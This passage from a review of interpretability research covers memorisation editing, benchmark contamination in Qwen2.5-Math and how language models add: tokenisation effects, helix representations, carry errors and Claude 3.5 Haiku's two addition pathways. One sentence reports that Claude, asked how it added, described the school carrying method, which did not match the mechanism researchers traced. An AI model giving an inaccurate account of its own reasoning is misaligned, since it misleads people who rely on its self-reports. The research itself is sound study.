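It is less certain how much curvature itself matters. The researchers also deleted the weakest directions of the weight matrices without measuring curvature, which cut recitation to 3.0 per cent for web text and 17.5 per cent for quotations. Perplexity was about the same. In the 1-billion-parameter version, the curvature method was clearly better on quotations, cutting recitation to 27.7 per cent, compared with 39.6 per cent for the other method.

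An experiment on images shows more clearly what the edit removes. The researchers trained an image classifier with random wrong labels on 10 per cent of its pictures. After the edit, the classifier gave the memorised label for 3.5 per cent of the mislabelled pictures, down from 81.6, and the true label for 66.5 per cent, up from 10.5. Like the addition model, it had learned the general rule despite memorising the errors.

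### Qwen's layers 18 to 20

Continuation tests showed that Qwen2.5 had probably memorised many MATH-500 problems, and Wu and colleagues suspected that training with random rewards merely led the model to recall the answers. In January 2026, Yan, Li and colleagues looked for the parts of the network responsible in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*. They compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B before and after training with such rewards, and treated questions it answered correctly only after training as leaked.

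Yan and colleagues first copied activations from the trained model into the original one, layer by layer. Patching the MLPs restored far more correct answers than patching attention. The effect was strong at all the early layers and ended abruptly at layer 21. They therefore single out layers 18 to 20 as the trigger for recall, although patching alone gives little reason to prefer them to layer 10. They also found support for these layers in a separate analysis of how the vectors for leaked questions diverge from those for other questions. Patching had no similar effect in Llama, but Llama had gained little from random rewards, so there was little to restore.

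In a more direct test, the researchers reset the MLPs in some layers to their original weights and measured accuracy on the leaked questions.

| Version of the model | MATH-500 (%) | MinervaMath (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 78 | 50 |
| After training with random or wrong rewards | 98 | 88 |
| Trained, with layers 18–20 reset | 86 | 72 |
| Trained, with layers 21–22 reset | 92 | 78 |
| Original, with only layers 21–22 from the trained model | 80 | 32 |

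Resetting layers 18 to 20 removed 12 of the 20 points gained on MATH-500 and 16 of the 38 gained on MinervaMath. Accuracy barely changed on questions the model had answered correctly all along. On LiveMathBench, which was released after the model, accuracy stayed at 70 per cent whatever the researchers reset. This check on clean problems is the best evidence that the layers have a specific role in answering the leaked questions and aren't just important for mathematics in general.

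Two results weaken the link between these layers and memorised answers. First, the original model solved 78 per cent of the MATH-500 questions in a group selected because it had got them wrong, so many of them must have entered the group through chance or different test settings. Second, MinervaMath shows the same pattern as MATH-500, although continuation tests had found almost no sign that the model had memorised the MinervaMath problems. Either the model had memorised the answers without the questions, or these layers affect something besides recall.

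Mixing trained and original weights can also lower accuracy by itself. Replacing layers 18 to 22 of the original model with their trained versions lowered its MinervaMath score from 50 to 46 per cent. These layers can't reproduce the gain from training on their own, and part of the loss after a reset may come from a mismatch between trained and original layers.

The researchers then strengthened or weakened ten neurons at a time. At layer 18, this raised accuracy on the contaminated sets by 4.4 per cent or lowered it by 3.8. Some effect was expected, because they had chosen the neurons partly for promoting the tokens of the correct answer. But the same procedure had no consistent effect on clean problems, which makes the result more informative than it would otherwise be.

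In a final experiment, a probe at layer 19 controlled when the neurons were weakened. It triggered on 79 of 128 leaked MATH-500 questions, and the model lost 19 correct answers. The probe never triggered on AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench, which shows that it was selective. The unchanged scores there don't show that the intervention was harmless, because the neurons were never weakened. Probes for training data often learn to recognise a dataset's style, and this one might have done so with MATH-500.

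A comparison within MATH-500 would avoid most of these problems. If layers 18 to 20 retrieve memorised answers, resetting them should lower the model's accuracy on the questions it can complete word for word, but not on the others. Because both groups of questions come from the same test, its style and date could not explain the difference.

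## Arithmetic tested against all four explanations

Competition problems such as those in MATH-500 differ in style, date and difficulty, and any of these differences can be mistaken for a sign of memorisation. Addition is much easier to control because every sum has one right answer and a short program can generate as many new sums as needed. Researchers have also studied addition with most of the available tests, from corpus counts to interventions. The results here are for models that add without a calculator or a program.

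### Sums a model could have stored

There are 90 million eight-digit numbers, which gives about 8 × 10¹⁵ ordered pairs to add. The training corpus for Qwen 2.5 had 18 trillion (1.8 × 10¹³) tokens. With three-digit tokens, each sum takes about 11 tokens: three for each of the two numbers, three for the answer, and two for the plus and equals signs. A corpus of that size containing only eight-digit sums would therefore cover about one pair in 5,000. A model that gets most random eight-digit sums right can't be recalling them whole.

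A model could, however, have memorised small sums. There are only 81 sums of two digits from 1 to 9 and 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and a web corpus could easily contain all of them many times over. Neither finding "6 + 9 = 15" in the corpus nor the loss of arithmetic after curvature editing settles whether the model memorised them.

A better test is to teach a model new answers to some problems and test it on the rest. Marques, Cesar and colleagues (2026) describe such a test for the 81 one-digit sums in *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning*. They train a small model on 57 of the sums with an invented rule, such as the correct sum plus 18, and test it on the other 24. For a control model, they instead add a random number from 1 to 18, chosen separately for each sum. Both models can memorise the 57 answers, but only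 the first has a rule it could learn and apply to the other 24.

A model that already knows how to add could follow this rule by adding 18 to its usual answer. The toolkit therefore includes a harder rule, in which the answer depends on the order of the numbers, so that 5 + 3 gives 26 and 3 + 5 gives 17. The manual describes the method but gives no results. The test would show how a model learns new answers, which may differ from how it learned 6 + 9 from ordinary text.

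### Frequent numbers and rare ones

GPT-3's developers argued that their model hadn't memorised its arithmetic, because exact phrases of the form "number + number =" were rare in its training data. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, replied that much simpler statistics could matter. They tested GPT-J and two smaller models trained on the Pile, and counted how often each number occurred in that dataset. The first number in each problem was below 100 and the second was between 1 and 50. They then compared the models' accuracy for the most frequent tenth of first numbers and the rarest tenth.

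With eight worked examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 89.6 per cent of additions and 42.9 per cent of multiplications right. Its accuracy was higher for the most frequent numbers than for the rarest, by 16.3 percentage points in addition and 74.6 in multiplication. When the researchers instead counted how often the first number occurred within a few words of the correct answer, the gaps rose to 29.6 points for addition and 86.0 for multiplication.

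These gaps don't show that GPT-J copied answers from its corpus. Frequent numbers tend to be small or round, and such numbers are easier to multiply by any method. This may explain much of the multiplication gap, but probably not all of it. For example, GPT-J's accuracy for 24 and 23 differed by more than 20 points, although the numbers are almost the same size.

Frequency could also improve accuracy without the training data containing the answers. If 24 appears more often than 23 in prices, dates and addresses, a model may represent 24 better and so calculate with it more accurately. Razeghi and colleagues say they are not making a causal claim. To test for copying, researchers could train two models on the same corpus, but add many extra uses of 23 to one model's training data, none of them in sums. If that model became better at adding 23, copied sums couldn't be the reason.

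The gap can disappear when a task has an easy rule. To convert decades into years, a model only has to put a zero after the number. With eight examples, GPT-J got 99.6 per cent of these conversions right and was as accurate on rare numbers as on frequent ones.

### Where the tokeniser cuts a number

Tokenisers that use three-digit groups can start from either end of a number. The choice changes the place value of the tokens.

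| Number | Grouped from the left | Grouped from the right |
|---|---|---|
| 1234567 | 123·456·7 | 1·234·567 |
| 12345678 | 123·456·78 | 12·345·678 |
| 123456789 | 123·456·789 | 123·456·789 |

With grouping from the left, the token 456 stands for 4,560 in the first number, 45,600 in the second and 456,000 in the third. With grouping from the right, the last token always contains the hundreds, tens and units, and the one before it contains the thousands.

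GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 group digits from the left. In *Tokenization counts*, Singh and Strouse tested 2023 versions of these models on numbers with seven to nine digits. They forced grouping from the right by writing the numbers with commas, as in 8,302,080. This raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6 to 97.8 per cent and GPT-4's from 84.4 to 98.9 per cent.

The commas changed more than the grouping, so the researchers ran controls. To check whether commas helped because they are common in written numbers, they tried spaces, full stops, dollar signs and hash signs. These worked about as well, even though numbers written like 8#302#080 are rare. Separators also add tokens, which give the model more computation before it answers. The researchers therefore tried separators that kept the grouping from the left, and extra spaces around the plus and equals signs, but accuracy did not improve as much. Zheng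 and colleagues also improved arithmetic by changing the grouping without adding any characters.

Most of GPT-3.5's errors occurred when the answer had more digits than either number being added, and it got only 8.25 per cent of these sums right. In almost all the wrong answers, the first three digits were right and the fourth was wrong.

| | Grouped from the left | Grouped from the right |
|---|---|---|
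| First number | 830·208·0 | 8·302·080 |
| Second number | 352·945·6 | 3·529·456 |
| Answer | 118·315·36 | 11·831·536 |

On the right, each group in the answer is the sum of the two groups above it, plus any carry. On the left, 830 and 352 plus a carry make 1,183, which is one digit too long for a token, so the model has to write 118 and start the next token with the 3. Singh and Strouse use this example to illustrate the misalignment between the tokens of the numbers and those of the answer, which they suspect causes the errors.

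The number of carries made no clear difference to accuracy, so harder arithmetic did not explain the errors. When examples in the prompt led GPT-3.5 to rewrite the sum with its digits grouped from the right before answering, it did almost as well as when it received the sum in that form.

These results also count against word statistics as the main cause of the errors. The researchers used the order in which byte pair encoding merged the tokens as a rough measure of frequency, and they found no strong effect on accuracy. Some developers have since changed their tokenisers. For example, the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) cites this work as the reason for grouping digits from the right.

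### Errors that recur every three digits

Similar patterns appear in newer models. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on adding two random numbers and writing only the answer. Each model was given 100 sums at every length from 1 to 100 digits. Accuracy fell as the numbers grew longer, but GPT-5 was more accurate when the length was a multiple of three, especially with longer numbers.

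GPT-5's tokeniser groups digits in threes from the left, so a 30-digit number becomes ten three-digit tokens. A 31-digit number ends with a one-digit token and a 32-digit number with a two-digit token. The peaks therefore occur at the lengths where every token has three digits.

Many of GPT-5's errors are misalignments, in which it adds the numbers as if one of them were shifted sideways. The correct answer to 555555 + 123456 is 679011, but shifting the first number one place to the left gives 5679006. Bie and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if its first six digits matched a shifted sum, which would rarely happen by chance. As the numbers got longer, the error rates of GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 followed a pattern that repeated every three digits. The error rates of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemma 3, which use single-digit tokens, did not. When GPT-4o and Claude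 misaligned a number, they most often shifted it by three places, while the models with single-digit tokens usually shifted it by one.

The training text could also produce a three-digit pattern, because English writers use commas to group digits in threes. But the single-digit models must have trained on plenty of such numbers too, and they don't show the pattern. Answers one digit longer than the numbers being added can't explain it either. They make up about 60 per cent of random sums at any length above a few digits, so they should lower accuracy about equally at lengths of 30, 31 and 32.

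The comparison is still between finished models that differ in many other ways. The single-digit models also made more misalignment errors overall, so three-digit tokens may help a model keep long numbers aligned, except when a number ends in a shorter token. A repeating pattern in the errors is good evidence that tokenisation affects them, but it doesn't show which tokeniser is better.

### Separating input tokens from output tokens

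*Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) compared tokenisers more directly by training small GPT-2-style models from scratch, and found that single-digit tokens consistently worked better than three-digit ones. But changing the tokeniser changes both how a model reads a sum and how it writes the answer, so the result doesn't show which change matters.

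Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, varied input and output tokenisation separately. They trained small four-layer transformers to add numbers of up to three digits, with answers no higher than 999. There were four types of model, because each could read the numbers as single digits or whole tokens and write the answer as three digits or one token. For 347 + 231, a model might read 3, 4, 7, +, 2, 3, 1 and =, then write the single token 578. All four types had the same architecture and vocabulary and trained on the same kind of sums.

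The researchers expected the output to matter more because, during training, a model that writes 5, 7 and 8 separately gets a correction for each digit, with ten options each time. A model that writes 578 as one token chooses from 1,000 options and gets a single correction. If it writes 579, that correction doesn't reflect that the first two digits were right.

In the main experiment, the models read and wrote numbers backwards, starting with the units. People add on paper in this order, which lets them, and the model, work out each digit without looking ahead. With the best training settings, models that wrote one digit at a time learned quickly and reliably, while models that wrote whole numbers at once often failed to learn the task well. How the models read the numbers made little difference to this pattern.

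The researchers then repeated the experiment with digits in the usual order. The table gives the average accuracy of the best saved models of each type, which the researchers later probed.

| Reads numbers as | Writes the answer as | Units first | Usual order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Digits | 100 | 100 |
| Whole tokens | Digits | 98.6 | 100 |
| Digits | One token | 98.9 | 95.7 |
| Whole tokens | One token | 85.3 | 89.9 |

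When digits are in the usual order, accuracy follows the way the output is split into tokens fairly closely. It does so less closely when the units come first. Among models that wrote the answer as one token, accuracy fell from 98.9 to 85.3 per cent when the input numbers were whole tokens instead of separate digits. Input tokens therefore matter in some cases, even if output tokens have more influence on how easily a model learns.

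Baeumel and colleagues then trained linear probes to read the digits of the answer from the residual stream at the equals sign, just before the model starts to write. In models that wrote the answer one digit at a time, starting with the units, the probes could read only the units digit. At the final layer, they identified the other two digits 10 to 18 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. In models that wrote the answer as one token, the probes could read all three digits by the last layer. How the input was split into tokens did not affect this pattern.

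Part of the second result follows from the design. A model about to write 578 as one token must have a final vector that points to that token, so the digits should be readable there. It is more informative that the later digits were not readable in the other models. Those models still wrote the later digits correctly, so they must have worked them out one at a time.

When the models wrote digits in the usual order, some of the later digits also became readable to linear probes. Take 347 + 258 = 605. The hundreds digits add up to 5, but the answer starts with 6 because of a carry that begins in the units column. To write the first digit, the model has to work out something about the later ones. In models that read whole tokens and wrote single digits, probe accuracy rose from 12 to 69 per cent for the second digit and from 18 to 56 per cent for the third. In models that also read single digits,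 it rose only to 29 and 13 per cent, although these models got every answer right. They may need only the carry, not the exact digits, or they may represent the digits in a form that linear probes miss.

Tokenisation therefore helps determine what the model represents at each point, so it is not just an alternative to internal representation as an explanation. The strength of this effect in large models is less certain. An earlier study by the same group found a separate pathway for each of the three digit positions in large models with multi-digit tokens, but only one pathway in large models with single-digit tokens. That fits the experiment, but these models use the same tokeniser for reading and writing, so the study can't separate the effect of input tokens from that of output tokens.

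Tokenisation also affects how to interpret comparisons between models. Baeumel and colleagues surveyed 120 recent papers on numerical reasoning and found that 83 compared models that use single-digit tokens with models that use multi-digit tokens, without mentioning the difference.

### Two pathways in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Large models can correctly answer sums they have probably never seen, so they must have some way of calculating them. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. They trained a second network to imitate the model's MLP layers using features, units that each respond to a recognisable pattern, such as a number ending in 6. They then followed how active features influenced one another, and checked the main steps by changing features in the original model.

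The model works out the answer along two pathways at once.

1. One pathway estimates the size of the answer. Its features respond to a number near 36 and a number near 60, and they activate another feature for sums near 92.
2. The other finds the last digit. It responds to one number ending in 6 and another ending in 9, and activates a feature for sums ending in 5.
3. Later layers combine the two results. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

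The second pathway works like a stored table of one-digit sums. The model has stored that 6 and 9 give a final 5, and it uses this in a sum it may never have seen, so the answer involves both memorisation and calculation. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding the units and carrying the 1, which doesn't match the process they found.

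The feature for 6 plus 9 is also active in text that contains no explicit sum. In one example, the model had to predict the publication year in a citation of the journal *Polymer*, volume 36. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume, gives 1995. The same feature was active in a table of astronomical measurements, where the model had to add about 39 minutes to a start time ending in 6.

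To test whether the citation was a memorised string, the researchers replaced the feature for 6 plus 9 with one for 9 plus 9, and the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This is strong evidence that the model was not just reciting that citation, because recitation would not explain why the last digit changed in this way. However, the researchers chose their examples from cases where the method worked. They say the method gives them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and even then captures only part of what the model does.

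### Numbers on a helix

The features in Claude show which steps the model takes but not how it represents the numbers themselves. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied this in GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, using numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the vector for a number *a* fits a shape called a generalised helix:

$$\text{helix}(a) = C\,\Big[\,a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \dots\Big], \qquad T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

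Here *C* is a matrix fitted to the model's activations. The first term places numbers along a straight line, with larger numbers farther out. Each pair of cosine and sine terms places numbers on a circle, where positions repeat every *T* steps. On the circle for *T* = 10, the numbers 6, 16 and 36 share a position because they have the same last digit. The circle for *T* = 2 separates odd numbers from even ones.

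On a circle, adding numbers means adding angles. For *T* = 10, each step of 1 is 36 degrees, so the number 36 lies at 216 degrees and 59 at 324 degrees. These add up to 540 degrees, a full turn plus 180 degrees, which is the position of numbers ending in 5. For *T* = 100, each step is 3.6 degrees, and the angles add up to 342 degrees, the position of 95. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm. In GPT-J, attention copies the two numbers to the end of the prompt, mostly in layers 9 to 14. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 produce the helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer.

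To test whether the model uses the helix, researchers patched activations from one sum into another, inserting only the part of a number's vector that the helix describes. They then measured how much this raised the score of the answer that the inserted number would give.

| What they inserted | Increase in the score |
|---|---|
| The full vector | 8.34 |
| Helix | 7.21 |
| Circles without the straight line | 6.83 |
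| The same number of main directions in the data | 6.13 |
| Polynomial curve | 3.09 |

The helix had about 86 per cent of the effect of the full vector. A flexible enough formula might fit almost any set of vectors, so the researchers also fitted a helix after shuffling the order of the numbers, and inserting that helix had no useful effect. Removing the original helix from the activations damaged addition about as much as removing the whole vector did.

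The helix describes other kinds of arithmetic less well. For division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and solving a simple equation, it did worse than the main directions in the data. The model probably represents something about numbers that the helix leaves out.

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) argues instead that models use a "bag of heuristics", with no single method. Many neurons each raise the score of answers with a certain property. One neuron, for instance, boosts answers that end in 005 or lie within a certain range. The two accounts may overlap, because a neuron that reads one circle of the helix would look like a simple rule about last digits. They differ on whether the neurons together carry out one general procedure.

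*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that Llama 3.1 8B uses a shared procedure for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. When asked which month comes six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 into February, rather than moving six steps around the circle on which models represent the months. It uses the same 28 neurons in layer 18 for all four kinds of problem, and these neurons form groups that each handle one repeating period.

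When the researchers copied the relevant activations from the month question into an ordinary addition prompt, the model often answered 14. Over 60 per cent of such patches gave either the expected sum or a number exactly 100 too high. In 63 per cent of the cases where the model named the wrong month, it had computed the right sum but converted it back into a month incorrectly.

This also shows why a clear shape in the activations isn't enough to explain an answer. The circle of months is easy to find at the word "August", but at the end of the prompt a circle for the answer appears only several layers after the addition. The periods that matter for the addition are 2, 5 and 10, as in decimal numbers, rather than 12. To change answers by adjusting these periods directly, the researchers had to make adjustments ten times larger than the original values, so other parts of the activations probably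 contribute too.

### Where the number patterns come from

A model could learn these periods from the training data. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined many kinds of models and found periods of 2, 5 and 10 in all of them. The same periods appear in a count of how often each number occurs in the corpus. Writers probably prefer round numbers, which would make multiples of five and ten unusually common.

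A period in the vectors therefore doesn't show that a model has learned anything useful about numbers. Fu and colleagues tested for this by using a linear probe to predict a number's last digit. On a scale where guessing gives 0 and perfect prediction gives 100, the probe scored 85 for a transformer with about 300 million parameters. For an LSTM, an older type of network, trained on the same data, the probe did no better than guessing, although the LSTM had a stronger period of 10.

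They then changed the training text to test what the transformer learned from. When they replaced every number with one drawn at random according to the numbers' overall frequencies, the periods remained but the probe performed no better than chance. When they swapped the numbers in one passage with those from another, the probe performed much worse. The transformer therefore learned the structure the probe uses from how numbers occur with words and with each other, as Karkada and colleagues' theory of co-occurrence would suggest.

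Models can also learn circular representations of numbers by training on sums, and the tokeniser affects whether they do. If an answer takes several three-digit tokens, the model has to work out the last token by adding the last three digits of each number and subtracting 1,000 if there is a carry. This is addition on a circle with 1,000 positions, and models trained this way developed circular representations. When the answer always fitted into one token, whether models developed these representations depended on the training algorithm. Corpus statistics and tokenisation can therefore each help produce the number geometry that a model later uses to add.

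### Good representations and long numbers

A model can represent numbers well and still be unable to add long ones. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) reports that training on sums made the remainders of the numbers and their sum easier to read from a model's activations. But accuracy collapsed on numbers with more digits than those in training. As the paper points out, longer numbers test both representing the digits and applying the procedure to them, so a failure doesn't show which skill is missing.

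Most errors by the strongest models that Bie and colleagues tested were either misalignments or mistakes in what they call close carries. These are columns whose digits, with any incoming carry, add up to 9 or 10, so a small error decides whether the model carries a 1. In 27 + 63, for example, the units add up to 10, and a model that misses the carry writes 80 instead of 90. The two kinds of error made up 87.9 per cent of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes, 62.9 per cent of GPT-5's and 92.4 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

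Close-carry errors occur in models with single-digit tokens and in those with three-digit tokens, so token boundaries are unlikely to be the main cause. The errors are more like rounding errors. *Close enough?* (2026) describes work on ten-digit sums in which Wen and colleagues found that answers were often off by one because noise pushed an internal carry signal over the boundary between two digits. If the model were recalling memorised sums, there would be no reason for its errors to cluster around 9 and 10.

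If a model makes an error at each close carry with probability *p*, independently of the others, its chance of getting a sum with *n* of them right is

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-p)^n$$

About a fifth of columns are close carries. If the chance of an error at each one is *p* = 0.02, a 50-digit sum, with about 10 close carries, has a 82 per cent chance of being right (0.98¹⁰). A 100-digit sum has about 20 and a 67 per cent chance. Bie and colleagues found that this formula often predicted where the first carry error would occur, and it fitted Gemma 3 especially well. Several models made fewer errors than predicted at the last close carry. A model whose accuracy falls steadily with length may therefore still have a good method for adding, with a small chance of error at each close carry.

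### What would overturn each explanation

Each explanation accounts for a different part of how models add, and each makes a prediction that could fail.

| Explanation | What it accounts for | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised text | One-digit sums, and perhaps other common small ones | A model answers 6 + 9 correctly although its training data never gave the answer in any form |
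| Tokenisation | GPT-3.5's errors in the fourth digit and GPT-5's better results at multiples of three | A model retrained on the same data with single-digit tokens keeps the same pattern |
| Corpus statistics | Possibly some of the accuracy gap between frequent and rare numbers | Researchers set the frequency of each number at random, and accuracy doesn't follow it |
| Internal representation | Correct answers to long, unseen sums, and the use of addition for dates and months | Changing the encoded numbers doesn't change the answer to match, or random changes of the same size work as well |

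The evidence is weakest for corpus statistics, because none of these studies changed how often a model saw particular numbers and then measured its addition. The Hubble models show that inserting text at random into training data is practical at a useful scale. A similar experiment with numbers would have to insert text that contained no sums and choose numbers of similar size, so that they differed only in frequency.
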